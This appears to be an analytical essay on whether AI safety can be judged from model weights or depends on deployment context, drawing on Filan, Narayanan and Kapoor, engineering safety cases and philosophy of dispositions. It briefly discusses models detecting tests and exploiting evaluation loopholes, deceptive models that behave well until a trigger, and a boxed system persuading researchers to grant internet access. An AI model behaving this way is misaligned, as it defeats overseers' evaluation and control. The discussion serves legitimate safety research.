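# Is AI Safety a Property of Model Weights or of Deployment?

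## Judging an AI model before it is used

Pre-deployment assessment checks an AI model for danger before anyone uses it. Companies assess their own models, and outside evaluators and some government bodies assess them too. Mostly they give the model tasks and examine its outputs. Some researchers hope to do better by examining the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and using them to classify the model as safe, dangerous or unknown. It is not clear that they can, partly for technical reasons and partly because people disagree about whether safety is a property of the model alone. If it is, an inspector with good enough tools could determine it from the weights. If it also depends on the setting in which the model is used, even perfect tools would show the inspector only part of what matters.

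Testing has become less dependable, which makes examining a model's internals more attractive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. If a model has recognised a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

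### The model and what surrounds it

Suppose a dental practice uses an AI assistant to answer messages from patients. The assistant runs on a neural network, a program made up of many simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. The model consists of these trained weights and the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), which together determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the file of weights to another computer and runs it with the same architecture has the same model.

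A dentist can do little with a bare model. Someone has to write instructions for it, connect it to the appointments calendar, store earlier messages for it to refer to, and add a filter that blocks advice about drug doses. The AI system is the model plus these additions. The deployment context is everything outside the weights that affects harm, which includes the calendar and the filter, but also the patients, how many of them write in, whether a receptionist reads the replies before they go out, and how easily a doctor could correct bad advice. At the same time, a bank might be using an identical copy of the weights to write payment software, giving the model permission to execute whatever it writes.

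Three more terms distinguish the ways harm can come about. A capability is something a model can do, such as writing a convincing letter in a dentist's name. A propensity is something it can do and tends to do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of hallucinating, or presenting false information as fact. An affordance is a resource or opportunity that a deployment gives a model for acting on the world, such as an email account that nobody checks.

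European regulators use nearly the same vocabulary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code from July 2025 for providers of the most advanced models, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, and groups contextual factors such as the number of users with the affordances. But it counts versions of a model with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same "model", so an evaluation under the code may cover a good deal that is not in the weights. This section uses "model" in the narrower sense.

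### Filan's filter

In March 2020 Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published a short research proposal on inspecting trained AI systems before they are deployed. Most people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as humans intend, start from a blueprint for a safe system and try to get it to work. Filan instead wanted to understand whatever systems other people built. He hoped that developers would then look inside a trained system and not deploy it if they saw that it was dangerous. He assumed that they would run such a check if it were simple, and would heed the result.

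Under this check, developers should be able to find out whether their system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction, and whether it might try. In the terms above, the first question is about capability and the second about propensity. Filan was less concerned with research groups that behave badly on purpose, or with separate releases that interact badly, though he thought the same research might help with the interactions. Neither question covers what the system will be connected to.

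Filan argued that developers can't rely on training or simulated tests because nobody can simulate deployment well enough. Some situations are too complicated, and he gave the example of everything that Amazon's chief executive might have to deal with. Others depend on the finished system, which may influence what situations it meets, and on people who learn from its predictions or look for ways to exploit it. The real world will also sometimes contain things that no training run could. In 2020, a developer could not show a system the prime factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that cryptographers had published as a challenge, because nobody knew them. A system with goals of its own might behave well until it saw those factors. The example is contrived, but it shows that a system could perform perfectly in training and still cause a disaster later.

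Filan wanted the verdict to be "zero-shot", a machine learning term for doing a task without having seen examples of it. The inspector has to recognise a dangerous system without having watched it do damage. Filan considered starting with simple systems, scaling up slowly and stopping when problems appear. He rejected this approach, arguing that somebody will always be the first to use a system of a given power in a given domain, and that the problems may arrive suddenly with the power. He seems right that the gradual approach can fail, but his argument doesn't show that inspection can succeed.

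The inspection Filan had in mind was mechanistic transparency, which he had already written about, as CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) records. Mechanistic transparency means understanding a program's internal structure well enough to know how it will behave on arbitrary inputs. Most interpretability research at the time tried to explain why a program gave a particular output. A commenter on the proposal illustrated the difference with chess. A human player may explain a queen move by saying she wanted to be more aggressive, while a simple chess program could only give an account of how many continuations it had searched and how it had scored them. Filan thought the human's answer was better for finding mistakes in the chess, but the program's was better for finding mistakes in the thinking, because it applies to every board and is less likely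 to have been made up afterwards.

Research of this general kind is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as understanding computational mechanisms. It supplies many of today's transparency tools, which are methods that draw conclusions about a model from its weights or internal activity as well as its outputs. Filan was stricter about such tools than most researchers are, because he did not want a learned system to inspect a model unless somebody had already made that system transparent and verified it. Otherwise, people would be relying on one opaque network to check another.

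The sharpest criticism came from Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at the same centre who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter and surveyed the field in the talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. Shah thought the research was worth doing but found the filter implausible, mainly because of cost. Researchers had by then spent roughly ten person-years trying to understand one image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, some 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train the network. Shah listed corrections that would shrink the ratio, such as including the cost of collecting data, but expected larger networks to be even harder to understand. He also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had argued that anyone who has to work out whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has "already lost". On that view, researchers should work instead on training processes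 that steer away from deceptive models.

Filan replied that the first attempt had taught researchers what to look for, and that they might be able to train networks to form modules that people could understand one at a time. Shah's figure comes from pioneering research, so it is a poor guide to what a routine inspection would require once the methods existed. Hubinger's point is harder to answer, but someone who trains a model by a careful process will still want to know whether the process worked. Filan likewise pictured transparency as the check at the end of somebody else's plan for building aligned AI.

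### Definitions that apply before the system runs

Even if transparency tools showed an inspector everything a network computes, she would still need to know which computations are bad. Filan therefore paired transparency with what he called agent foundations, a theory of what agents look like and which structural facts about them lead to unwanted behaviour. He hoped this theory would define terms like "agent", "belief" and "preference" in a way that an inspector could apply to a network before anyone ran it.

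That requirement rules out a lot. Filan sorted definitions by the facts they refer to:

- A structural definition refers to facts that are easily accessible before the system runs.
- A performance-based definition refers to facts that people can learn once the system is running.
- A subjective definition refers to an observer's beliefs or preferences about the system.

He rejected performance-based definitions because the system may already be doing harm by the time anyone can apply one. Subjective definitions fail because they do not point to anything easy to measure. One proposal he considered defines an agent as a system whose behaviour we cannot usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it comes close to optimising some objective. This definition has both faults, because what counts as a useful prediction depends on who is predicting, and the behaviour shows up only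 when the system runs.

There is a cheap way to turn a subjective definition into a structural one, and Filan was careful to block it. "Frightening" could mean that the nearest human, when asked, says she is frightened. That is a checkable fact, but it is no help to the human, who wanted the definition in order to decide whether to be frightened. A better conversion works out which circumstances would justify a rational observer in holding the belief, and then refers to those circumstances. His model for this was temperature. Physicists can define it as the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, at fixed volume and particle number:

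T = (∂E/∂S) at constant V, N

Filan classed this as subjective, presumably because entropy can be interpreted as a measure of what an observer does not know about the system's exact state. But one can also measure temperature by placing a thermometer against the system, waiting for the two to reach equilibrium and taking the reading. For a rational observer, the two methods agree on almost every system. Filan wanted a similar instrument for measuring agency.

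He admitted that he might not get one. "Optimisation" and "belief" had long lacked a satisfactory computational definition, and it might be impossible to extract the information an inspector needs from a typical network in a reasonable computing time.

The trouble is worse, I think, for the word "dangerous", though Filan did not press the point.

In ordinary speech, a thing is dangerous if it is likely to cause harm. An AI system causes harm only after it starts running, and the harm is to people and things outside it. An inspector who wants to call a model dangerous before it is used therefore needs to find a structural feature that can serve as a proxy for danger, and needs a good reason to believe that models with that feature go on to cause harm. That reason must include facts about the world in which the model will be used.

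### "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know"

Another commenter asked Filan whether his filter could ever catch every unsafe system. He replied that he imagined a set of transparency tools that would together classify a system as "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and that the question was how often the result had to be "don't know". He noted that analysis tools typically work only on certain types of system and that developers train networks in many ways, so developers would have to make some effort to build systems that the existing tools could handle. He added that this was a quick answer and that he had not thought much about the matter.

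Letting an inspector answer "unknown" instead of "safe" or "dangerous" improves on a plain pass or fail, because she can be honest about a network she cannot read. Filan was right to ask how often a tool abstains, since one that always does is useless even though it makes no mistakes. But he attributed abstention only to a mismatch between the tool and the network. Even with better tools, an inspector who could read a network perfectly might still have to answer "unknown", because the answer depends on whether the model will be booking dental appointments or moving a bank's money.

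### Where deployment begins

Filan wanted to judge a system before deployment, and Shah asked when deployment begins. Shah pointed out that most training methods already involve the system acting, and that many interpretability techniques compute a network's outputs on chosen inputs, which looks a lot like running it. Some systems are also exposed to the world gradually. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It did most of its training in simulation, but during training it also played increasingly skilled humans, and OpenAI eventually let anyone on the internet play against it in an event called Arena. Shah said the line is fairly crisp for questions of governance, where deployment begins when outsiders start to interact with the system in earnest, which for OpenAI Five was the launch of Arena. He found the distinction much less useful for alignment.

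Filan replied that he wanted the analysis done before the system controlled actuators (the parts through which it acts on the world) that would let it cause a catastrophe. He conceded that he had been treating that point as the end of training, though the two need not coincide. By this standard, running a network to study it would be risky if its outputs reached such actuators, but might be acceptable in a well-built sandbox. He said he was "basically abstracting away" from the problem of working out when a network has access to such actuators, and hoped somebody else would solve it.

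This is a reasonable way to limit a research project, but it is less suitable for an inspector who has to sign a verdict, because the half of the problem Filan set aside and the half he kept depend on each other. His examples of actuators were the ability to send things over the internet and a computer screen with a human watching it. A screen is harmless in front of most programs, and can lead to catastrophe only if the program is able to persuade the person watching to do something terrible. The inspector therefore can't tell which actuators are dangerous without knowing the model's capabilities, or whether those capabilities matter without knowing the actuators.

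An evaluator who judges a model before it is used has to do so without knowing how it will be deployed. She might try to cover every possible deployment, but then a very capable model will almost never pass, since somebody could always connect it to something terrible. Or she might limit her verdict to a stated set of deployment contexts, called a context class, and say nothing about the rest. The second approach looks more promising, but it changes what she is claiming, and how much it changes depends on what sort of property safety is. Safety might be an intrinsic property, which a thing has whatever its surroundings, as people usually take mass to be. It might be a relational property, which a thing has only with respect to something else, as a key fits a particular lock. Or it might be a disposition, which is defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass is fragile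 even while it is packed in a box, and perhaps a model can be dangerous in the same way while it is stored on a disk.

The inspector must first decide which of these she is looking for. She must then work out what has to combine with a model before it does harm, and define "safe" in a way that makes her question answerable. She needs evidence of how much behaviour changes when only the deployment changes, and a realistic idea of what transparency tools can find. She must also consider whether her verdict would still hold after someone modified the model. She can then decide whether to answer "safe", "dangerous" or "unknown".

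## Whether safety is a property that weights can have

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that an inspector could judge very little about a model's safety from its weights alone. In their view, with a few exceptions, a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context. They thought that companies, researchers and policymakers all assumed, mostly without noticing, that safety is a property of models.

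### The phishing email

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of such an email can be ordinary. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a simulated scam that reporters and a Harvard researcher planned with chatbots and tested on 108 elderly volunteers. One email, which a real charity could have sent word for word, invited older people to read about the Silver Hearts Foundation, a made-up new charity supposedly offering the elderly care and companionship.

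The argument runs as follows:

1. A phishing email is malicious because of the page or attachment it leads to. Its text may be identical to that of a legitimate email.
2. A criminal can ask a model for the text without showing it the page or attachment.
3. So a model can receive exactly the same input from a criminal and from a marketing department.
4. The weights and the input together fix the probability of each possible output, so the model is equally likely to help either of them.
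5. A model that refuses the criminal must therefore refuse the marketing department too.

The conclusion is that no change to the model alone can stop it from helping with phishing unless it also stops writing ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state the fourth step, but it explains why better training would not help. A smarter model could ask where the link leads, but the criminal could lie.

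They make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. They also apply it to disinformation, citing research that found true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. So even a model that never wrote a false sentence could supply material for a campaign, and the campaigners could add the misleading context themselves.

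The second step is the easiest to challenge. It holds for a single email, but a criminal who wants a model to run the whole operation has to reveal much more. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe such an operation as something testers should watch for. In it, the AI system scans social media, writes the email, takes over an account, copies the data and hides the traces. Models now often work as agents on long tasks like this, so the input contains more evidence of misuse than it did in 2024. A criminal can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces, but then he has to put them together himself, which makes the model less useful to him.

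The essay is mainly about misuse, which it takes to include students cheating on their homework. It says its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and some other failures. It also allows exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Intimate images made without consent were originally listed too, but that example was withdrawn after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. The correction clarifies that a model can reliably refuse a kind of output only if the request and the output are enough to identify the harm.

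But Filan also wanted to know whether a system might itself try to cause a catastrophe, and the phishing argument helps much less with that question. If a model deceives its users in pursuit of its own aim, the harmful purpose is part of the model's computation and nobody has to hide it from the model, so the first three steps fail. Context still matters, because such a model may do little damage without access to anything important, but an inspector would have something to look for in the weights.

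The title also goes further than the argument supports. A model that can't write a coherent sentence is useless for phishing in any context, and an inspector could tell that from the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a model capable of writing a phishing email can't be designed to deny that ability only to criminals. A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil thought the title was overstated for another reason. People can misuse planes and drugs too, but regulators still require both to be safe in ordinary use, and they closely examine the properties of the products themselves to check this.

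### Valves, robots and motors

Safety engineers held a relational view long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has written about software safety since the 1980s, treats safety as a property of a whole system that emerges from how its parts interact. On this view, nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in, and a system can cause an accident even when every part works as specified.

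McDermid, Jia and Habli, of the University of York, apply this tradition to AI in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because it assesses a product where people will use it. AI developers mostly do "upstream" safety, which assesses a general-purpose model before anyone has settled on an application. Their example is a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near it.

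From the downstream point of view, the capabilities that AI developers test for are not yet hazards. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, lists a model's ability to acquire resources and run additional copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model might use this ability to produce pictures of cats, to search for signs of cancer, or to do many kinds of harm. They also note that traditional engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. They say that whether this gap is as enormous as it looks depends on what the model is for.

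Even so, engineers do sometimes assess a part on its own. A car industry standard, ISO 26262, allows for a "safety element out of context", a component analysed independently of any particular vehicle. One of the three authors advised on a case like this, a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might put one on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The authors found that covering all the possible uses was harder than analysing one actual design. The motor had only a few sensible positions in a car, and nobody has a comparable list of uses for a language model.

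An inspector can judge a model safe without knowing its setting if the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. Some proposals for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, include this argument from inability. McDermid and colleagues doubt that it can be strong without a full understanding of the model, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models. Still, good transparency tools would help most with this kind of argument, which gets harder to make as models improve.

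### Where to intervene

In May 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe published *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or the deployment. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other don't help.

This advice is sensible, but the fact that developers can make harm less likely by retraining a model doesn't show that safety is intrinsic to the model. A relation between two things can change when only one of them changes. Filing down a key's teeth, for example, can stop it from opening a door, even though whether it opens the door also depends on the lock. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept O'Keefe's point. They had largely accepted it already, since they wanted developers to train models to refuse requests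 for sexual images of children, and said that aligning models was not useless.

Their own essay makes a similar unsupported inference in the opposite direction. They argue that because safety is not a model property, defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model. That claim alone doesn't support the recommendation, just as a homeowner who knows that whether a key works depends on the lock still has no reason to change the lock rather than the key. Their practical reasons are better. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have had decades to improve. A company reviewing an account can look at hundreds of queries together, while a model has to respond to each request as it comes. The strength of these reasons depends on the threat, and they are much weaker if the model itself is trying to evade the defences.

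Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations better supports the relational view. They want evaluators to measure marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In 2024, they and their colleagues had judged that open models at that time added little risk in automatically finding software flaws, but a substantial amount in producing intimate images without consent. Marginal risk can't be intrinsic to the weights, because the same file would add more risk if it were the first of its kind than if a hundred similar models were already available.

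### Whether "safe" needs a standard

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, AI risk researcher David Manheim argued that engineers verify a product by checking it against requirements, so there must be some requirement it could fail. The makers of a metal rod, for example, can rate it for a certain load, over a certain time, within a certain temperature range, and testers can then pass or fail it for a given application. Language models have no such specification. Manheim concluded that a model is unsafe if it is released without a statement of what people can safely use it for and without evidence that it has met a relevant standard.

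A commenter replied by imagining the same rod in a car, where it meets the safety standard for that part. If the standard didn't exist, the car would be exactly as safe, though using the rod would be much less wise. Another commenter pointed out that no official standard defines whether a grizzly bear is safe, yet people can still talk sensibly about the situations in which one is.

These objections refute Manheim's original claim. Whether a rod will hold depends on the rod and the load, and a committee can't change that by publishing a document. Manheim agreed that some things are safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone knows, and offered a longer title to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what being unsafe in that respect would mean. That weaker claim is right. An inspector needs a standard before she can sign off on the rod, even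 though the rod can be strong enough without one. Similarly, a developer who says "we found nothing wrong" without having said what would count as wrong has told the customer very little.

A verdict can include a context and still be about the object. "Holds 500 kilograms at room temperature" describes the rod, and it will still be true of it next week in another building. Another of Manheim's commenters went further and wrote that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications of them. But he made an exception for what he called exotic concerns about "inner-optimizers", models that have come to pursue objectives of their own. An inspector in Filan's position can't set those concerns aside, because they are among the main things she has been asked to look for.

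### Capability and propensity as dispositions

A rod's strength is a disposition. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats the capabilities and propensities of AI systems as dispositions too, arguing that they are intrinsic features of a system which show up as behaviour only under certain conditions. The idea of a disposition has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of words for dispositions includes "capability" and "tendency", along with Locke's "power" and Aristotle's "dunamis".

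They express a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

For a wine glass, v is the behaviour of interest, which is breaking. The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the features of the situation that help to cause the behaviour, mainly the force of the blow, and θ (theta) stands for the features of the glass that combine with the blow, such as its material. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability that the glass breaks, given how hard something hits it and what sort of glass it is. To measure fragility, an engineer keeps the type of glass the same, varies the force and records how the probability of breaking changes. A more fragile glass tends to break at a lower force.

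For a model's ability at arithmetic, v is a correct answer, π might be the number of digits, and θ is whatever in the model combines with the problem to produce the answer. Voudouris and colleagues call this a capability because the probability of a correct answer changes with the difficulty of the task, whereas the probability of a behaviour that reflects a propensity changes with the incentives. A model's propensity to give harmful instructions might depend on whether the request makes the instructions sound justified, or on signs that someone is monitoring the conversation.

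Average test scores don't give the inspector a curve like this. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone who has no theory of heat and tests a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. Five of them react, so she reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the number also depends on which indicators she happened to use. A report that a model refused 98% of harmful requests has the same defect if nobody can say what distinguished the other 2%.

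Voudouris and colleagues argue that a disposition can be intrinsic and still be found without looking inside. An engineer can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing how its molecules are arranged, and an evaluator can find the point at which a model starts to fail without any mechanistic interpretability. Reading the weights is also not enough by itself, though they don't discuss this. Even if the whole basis of a disposition lies in the weights, an inspector still has to work out how the model would behave under each condition, and that might be harder than testing it.

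Some tasks are too dangerous to test directly. For example, nobody should ask a model to design a working biological weapon to see whether it will. For these cases, the paper recommends testing the model on harmless tasks that share relevant features with the dangerous one and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails. The paper acknowledges that finding these shared features is the main scientific difficulty. There is no established theory yet of what makes a cyberattack hard for a language model, so the extrapolation is less well supported than it is in engineering.

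They also insist that evaluators specify what has the disposition. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and box together may survive a fall. Similarly, a bare model and the AI system built around it have different dispositions. If volunteers use a model to try to break into a computer, the result may depend more on the volunteers than on the model.

### Protective spells and antidotes

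Philosophers have argued for decades about cases like the glass in the box. The simplest theory is that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, meaning it is disposed to pass current to whatever touches it, but no current would flow if something did touch it. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if testing for it would make it disappear.

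In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer is fond of a particular glass, which is identical to the other fragile glasses from the same production line. He does nothing to the glass but watch it, ready to cast a spell that will make it tough the moment anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but Lewis thought it was plainly as fragile as the others. He relied on the principle that two things have the same dispositions if they are exact duplicates in themselves and subject to the same laws of nature.

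He therefore replaced the simple theory with one that refers to a causal basis, a property of the thing that helps produce the response. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if something struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile under this theory because, when struck, it would break if the spell didn't remove B.

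Applied to AI, Lewis's principle means that the dental practice and the bank from the previous section have models with the same dispositions, since they have copies of the same weights. It also means that a clean record can be weak evidence of a model's dispositions. If a company switches every conversation to a weaker model as soon as the user mentions nerve agents, the stronger model will never explain how to make one on that service. But it remains just as disposed to do so, and that disposition will show when someone runs the weights without the switch and asks.

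Most safeguards work like antidotes instead. The philosopher Alexander Bird pointed out in 1998 that an antidote can stop a poison from killing without changing the poison. In *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), he explains that a fink removes the causal basis of a disposition, while an antidote leaves the basis alone and interferes with the other conditions it needs. Lewis's repair therefore doesn't cover antidotes. A shock-absorbing device attached to a glass, an example in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, works like an antidote, and so does a filter that deletes a model's advice about drug doses before the patient reads it.

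One might try to mention antidotes in the definition of the disposition. Arsenic would then be disposed to kill people who haven't taken dimercaprol, a treatment for arsenic poisoning, and poisons in general would be disposed to kill people who haven't taken any antidote. Bird objects with the case of a patient who has taken dimercaprol and is then bitten by a cobra. The venom kills him because dimercaprol doesn't counteract it. But a disposition to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison can't explain his death, since he had taken one. Bird also says that nobody could list all the antidotes.

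An inspector who wrote "dangerous unless there are safeguards" would have the same problem. The bank may have an excellent filter for suspicious payments, but it won't stop the model from giving a customer ruinous advice. The inspector has to say which safeguard stops which harm. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, another philosopher, Gundersen, replied to Bird that the apparent counterexamples disappear once we state whether the conditions for the disposition include the antidote. Bird disputed this in 2000. Whoever is right about dispositions, Gundersen's demand is a good rule for anyone who issues verdicts, because it requires them to state what the verdict assumes about the surroundings.

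Refusals are more awkward, because developers usually train them into the same weights that hold the dangerous knowledge, so the protective device is now part of the glass. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, suggests that dispositions can't have intrinsic finks or antidotes. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue similarly that if a person fails to follow a rule partly because of lasting, internal interference, we can't say that he has a straightforward disposition to follow it which something else is masking. By this reasoning, a model that has thoroughly learnt to refuse is not disposed to give the recipe at all. Lewis disagreed, and accepted that a single thing could be disposed both to break when struck and not to break when struck.

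The inspector can mostly avoid this dispute by distinguishing capability from propensity. She can report that the model is able to produce the recipe but strongly tends to refuse, and describe the conditions under which she found that this tendency failed. If she wrote only that the model was "not disposed" to help, her readers might think that the knowledge was gone.

### Fragile like a glass, or fitted like a key

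So far, the behaviour v has been something the model does, such as writing an email or giving a recipe. Harm comes later and happens to other people, so even if we knew p(v | π, θ) perfectly, we would still have to ask what the behaviour leads to. Someone can accept everything Voudouris and colleagues say about capabilities and still doubt that danger is intrinsic.

An example from Lewis illustrates this doubt. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is a dangerous man to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither. Lewis insisted that the disposition to hurt people who bother Willie belongs to the brother, since its causal basis is in the brother. A feeble model connected to a system that makes payments without any check is in much the same position as Willie. People might well call the model dangerous, but the cause of the danger would not be in its weights.

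In 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on an object's surroundings. Lewis and others held that all dispositions are intrinsic, and Seungbae Park also disputes her case. Her best-known example is a key's power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, although nothing has happened to the key. Similarly, a town becomes less vulnerable to floods when someone builds a sea wall further along the coast.

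A defender of Lewis can reply that the key still has an intrinsic disposition to open locks of a certain shape, and that only the door's lock has changed. For the inspector's purposes the two descriptions are nearly equivalent, but the second is more useful because it separates what she can learn from the key from what she must learn from the door. Similarly, a model's disposition to find and exploit a certain type of flaw in payment software is a property of its weights, but whether it can empty this bank's accounts also depends on whether the bank has fixed the flaw.

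Two more of Lewis's examples bear on whether "dangerous" is more like "fragile" or more like "opens the front door". Styrofoam dishes make a distinctive sound when struck, and Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who comes and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but calling it fragile seems misleading at best, because fragile things break by a more direct process. HIV also works indirectly, by weakening the body's defences so that other infections kill the patient, but people still call it a lethal virus.

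The word "dangerous" seems to work like "lethal". HIV is lethal only where other infections exist, but we ignore this condition because they exist everywhere. Similarly, people who call a model dangerous without mentioning a context are assuming the world as it is, with its criminals and badly maintained computers. If a model gives a criminal what he needs to attack a hospital, it is a poor defence to say that the criminal did the rest. The assumption is reasonable, and it lets an inspector say something about a model's danger without knowing who the customer is. But it is still an assumption about the world, and she couldn't have learned it from the weights.

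The word also needs a threshold, or it would apply even to keyboards. Setting one is hard in cases like phishing, where the skill that helps an attacker may also help a defender. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) examined language models in both roles.

The label "safe" depends more on a model's surroundings than the label "dangerous" does. One realistic setting in which a model does serious harm may be enough to show that it is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out serious harm in every setting the verdict covers. Similarly, a bear in a zoo is still a dangerous animal even though the visitors behind the glass are safe. An inspector who has only the weights will therefore usually find it easier to justify "dangerous" than "safe", unless the model is too weak to do much in any setting.

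### An intrinsic basis for a relational verdict

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides using "safety" for different things. Narayanan and Kapoor can grant that a model carries its capabilities and propensities into every deployment. Their own argument requires this, because nobody would worry about phishing if the weights didn't make the model good at writing emails. Someone who thinks safety is at least partly intrinsic can grant that these dispositions are not yet harm, and that calling a model "safe" is incomplete without specifying a setting. Neither side can keep the extreme version of its view, because the weights don't settle everything, but some questions about safety make sense before anyone has specified a deployment.

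McDermid and colleagues outline a division of labour along these lines. In their plan for a safety case, the argument about the model is part of an argument about the system, which is part of a wider ethical argument. People who study the model would identify the general ways it can go wrong, and people who study the application would work out what each one means there. For example, models tend to fail when conditions differ from their training. For a self-driving car moving from France to Germany, this raises specific questions, such as whether the road signs have the same meanings, and whether they are the same size so that the car can detect them from as far away. McDermid and colleagues say that connecting the two kinds of analysis still needs research.

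For the dental practice, the inspector might report that the model tends to state a dose confidently even when a patient hasn't mentioned her other medicines. This finding is about the weights, so it would be equally true of the bank's copy, where it hardly matters. Whether it makes the dental assistant unsafe depends on how reliably the filter catches messages about doses and whether the receptionist reads what gets through.

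## What has to combine before a model does harm

A patient at the dental practice takes a harmful dose only if the model suggests one, the filter misses it, the receptionist doesn't read the reply and the patient believes it. An inspector with just the weights can study only the first of these conditions, so she needs a way to separate the model's contribution from the rest.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI models, starts with an AI system's effects on the world and works back through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities and the affordances available to it. The capabilities and propensities come from the algorithms the system has learned, which depend on the training data and the amount of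 computing power used in training. The framework then traces these causes back to people's decisions about how to train the system, who may use it and how carefully to guard the weights. Auditors would check all of these to find sources of risk before they do damage.

### Three senses of "can"

People who say that a model "can" do something may mean quite different things. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three:

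- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it already has.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

Their example of a purely absolute capability is a trained chatbot in cold storage, meaning its file is on a disk and no computer has loaded it. The chatbot is absolutely capable of holding a conversation. It has no contextual capability to do so, and no reachable capability either, because a file can't load itself. Their example of reachable capability is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers on its own but, given a web browser, could get the right answer from an online calculator.

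The paper gives these definitions in words, but a little notation makes it easier to see how they behave. Let B(A) be the set of things a system could do if it had the set of affordances A, and let A₀ be the affordances it has now. Then:

contextual = B(A₀)

reachable = everything in B(A), for any A the system could get to from A₀

absolute = everything in B(A), for any A at all

If someone connects the system to the internet, A₀ grows. The contextual capabilities grow with it, and the reachable ones usually do too. The absolute capabilities stay the same because their definition doesn't depend on A₀ and already includes whatever the system would do with an internet connection. Absolute capability is therefore constant by definition as affordances grow, so nobody needs an experiment to confirm it.

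Training can have the opposite effect, increasing a language model's absolute capabilities enormously while hardly changing its contextual capabilities. This is because a model learning from a fixed collection of text can only output predictions for the text it is given. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat absolute capability and affordances as independent quantities, and want more auditing when either increases.

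In practice the two may not be independent. A very capable system is worth stealing, and it may also be better at copying itself to another computer. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only connection to the world is a terminal where researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might talk them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are larger than its contextual ones. As with Filan's screen, an inspector has to consider what such a system could obtain through its connections, as well as list them.

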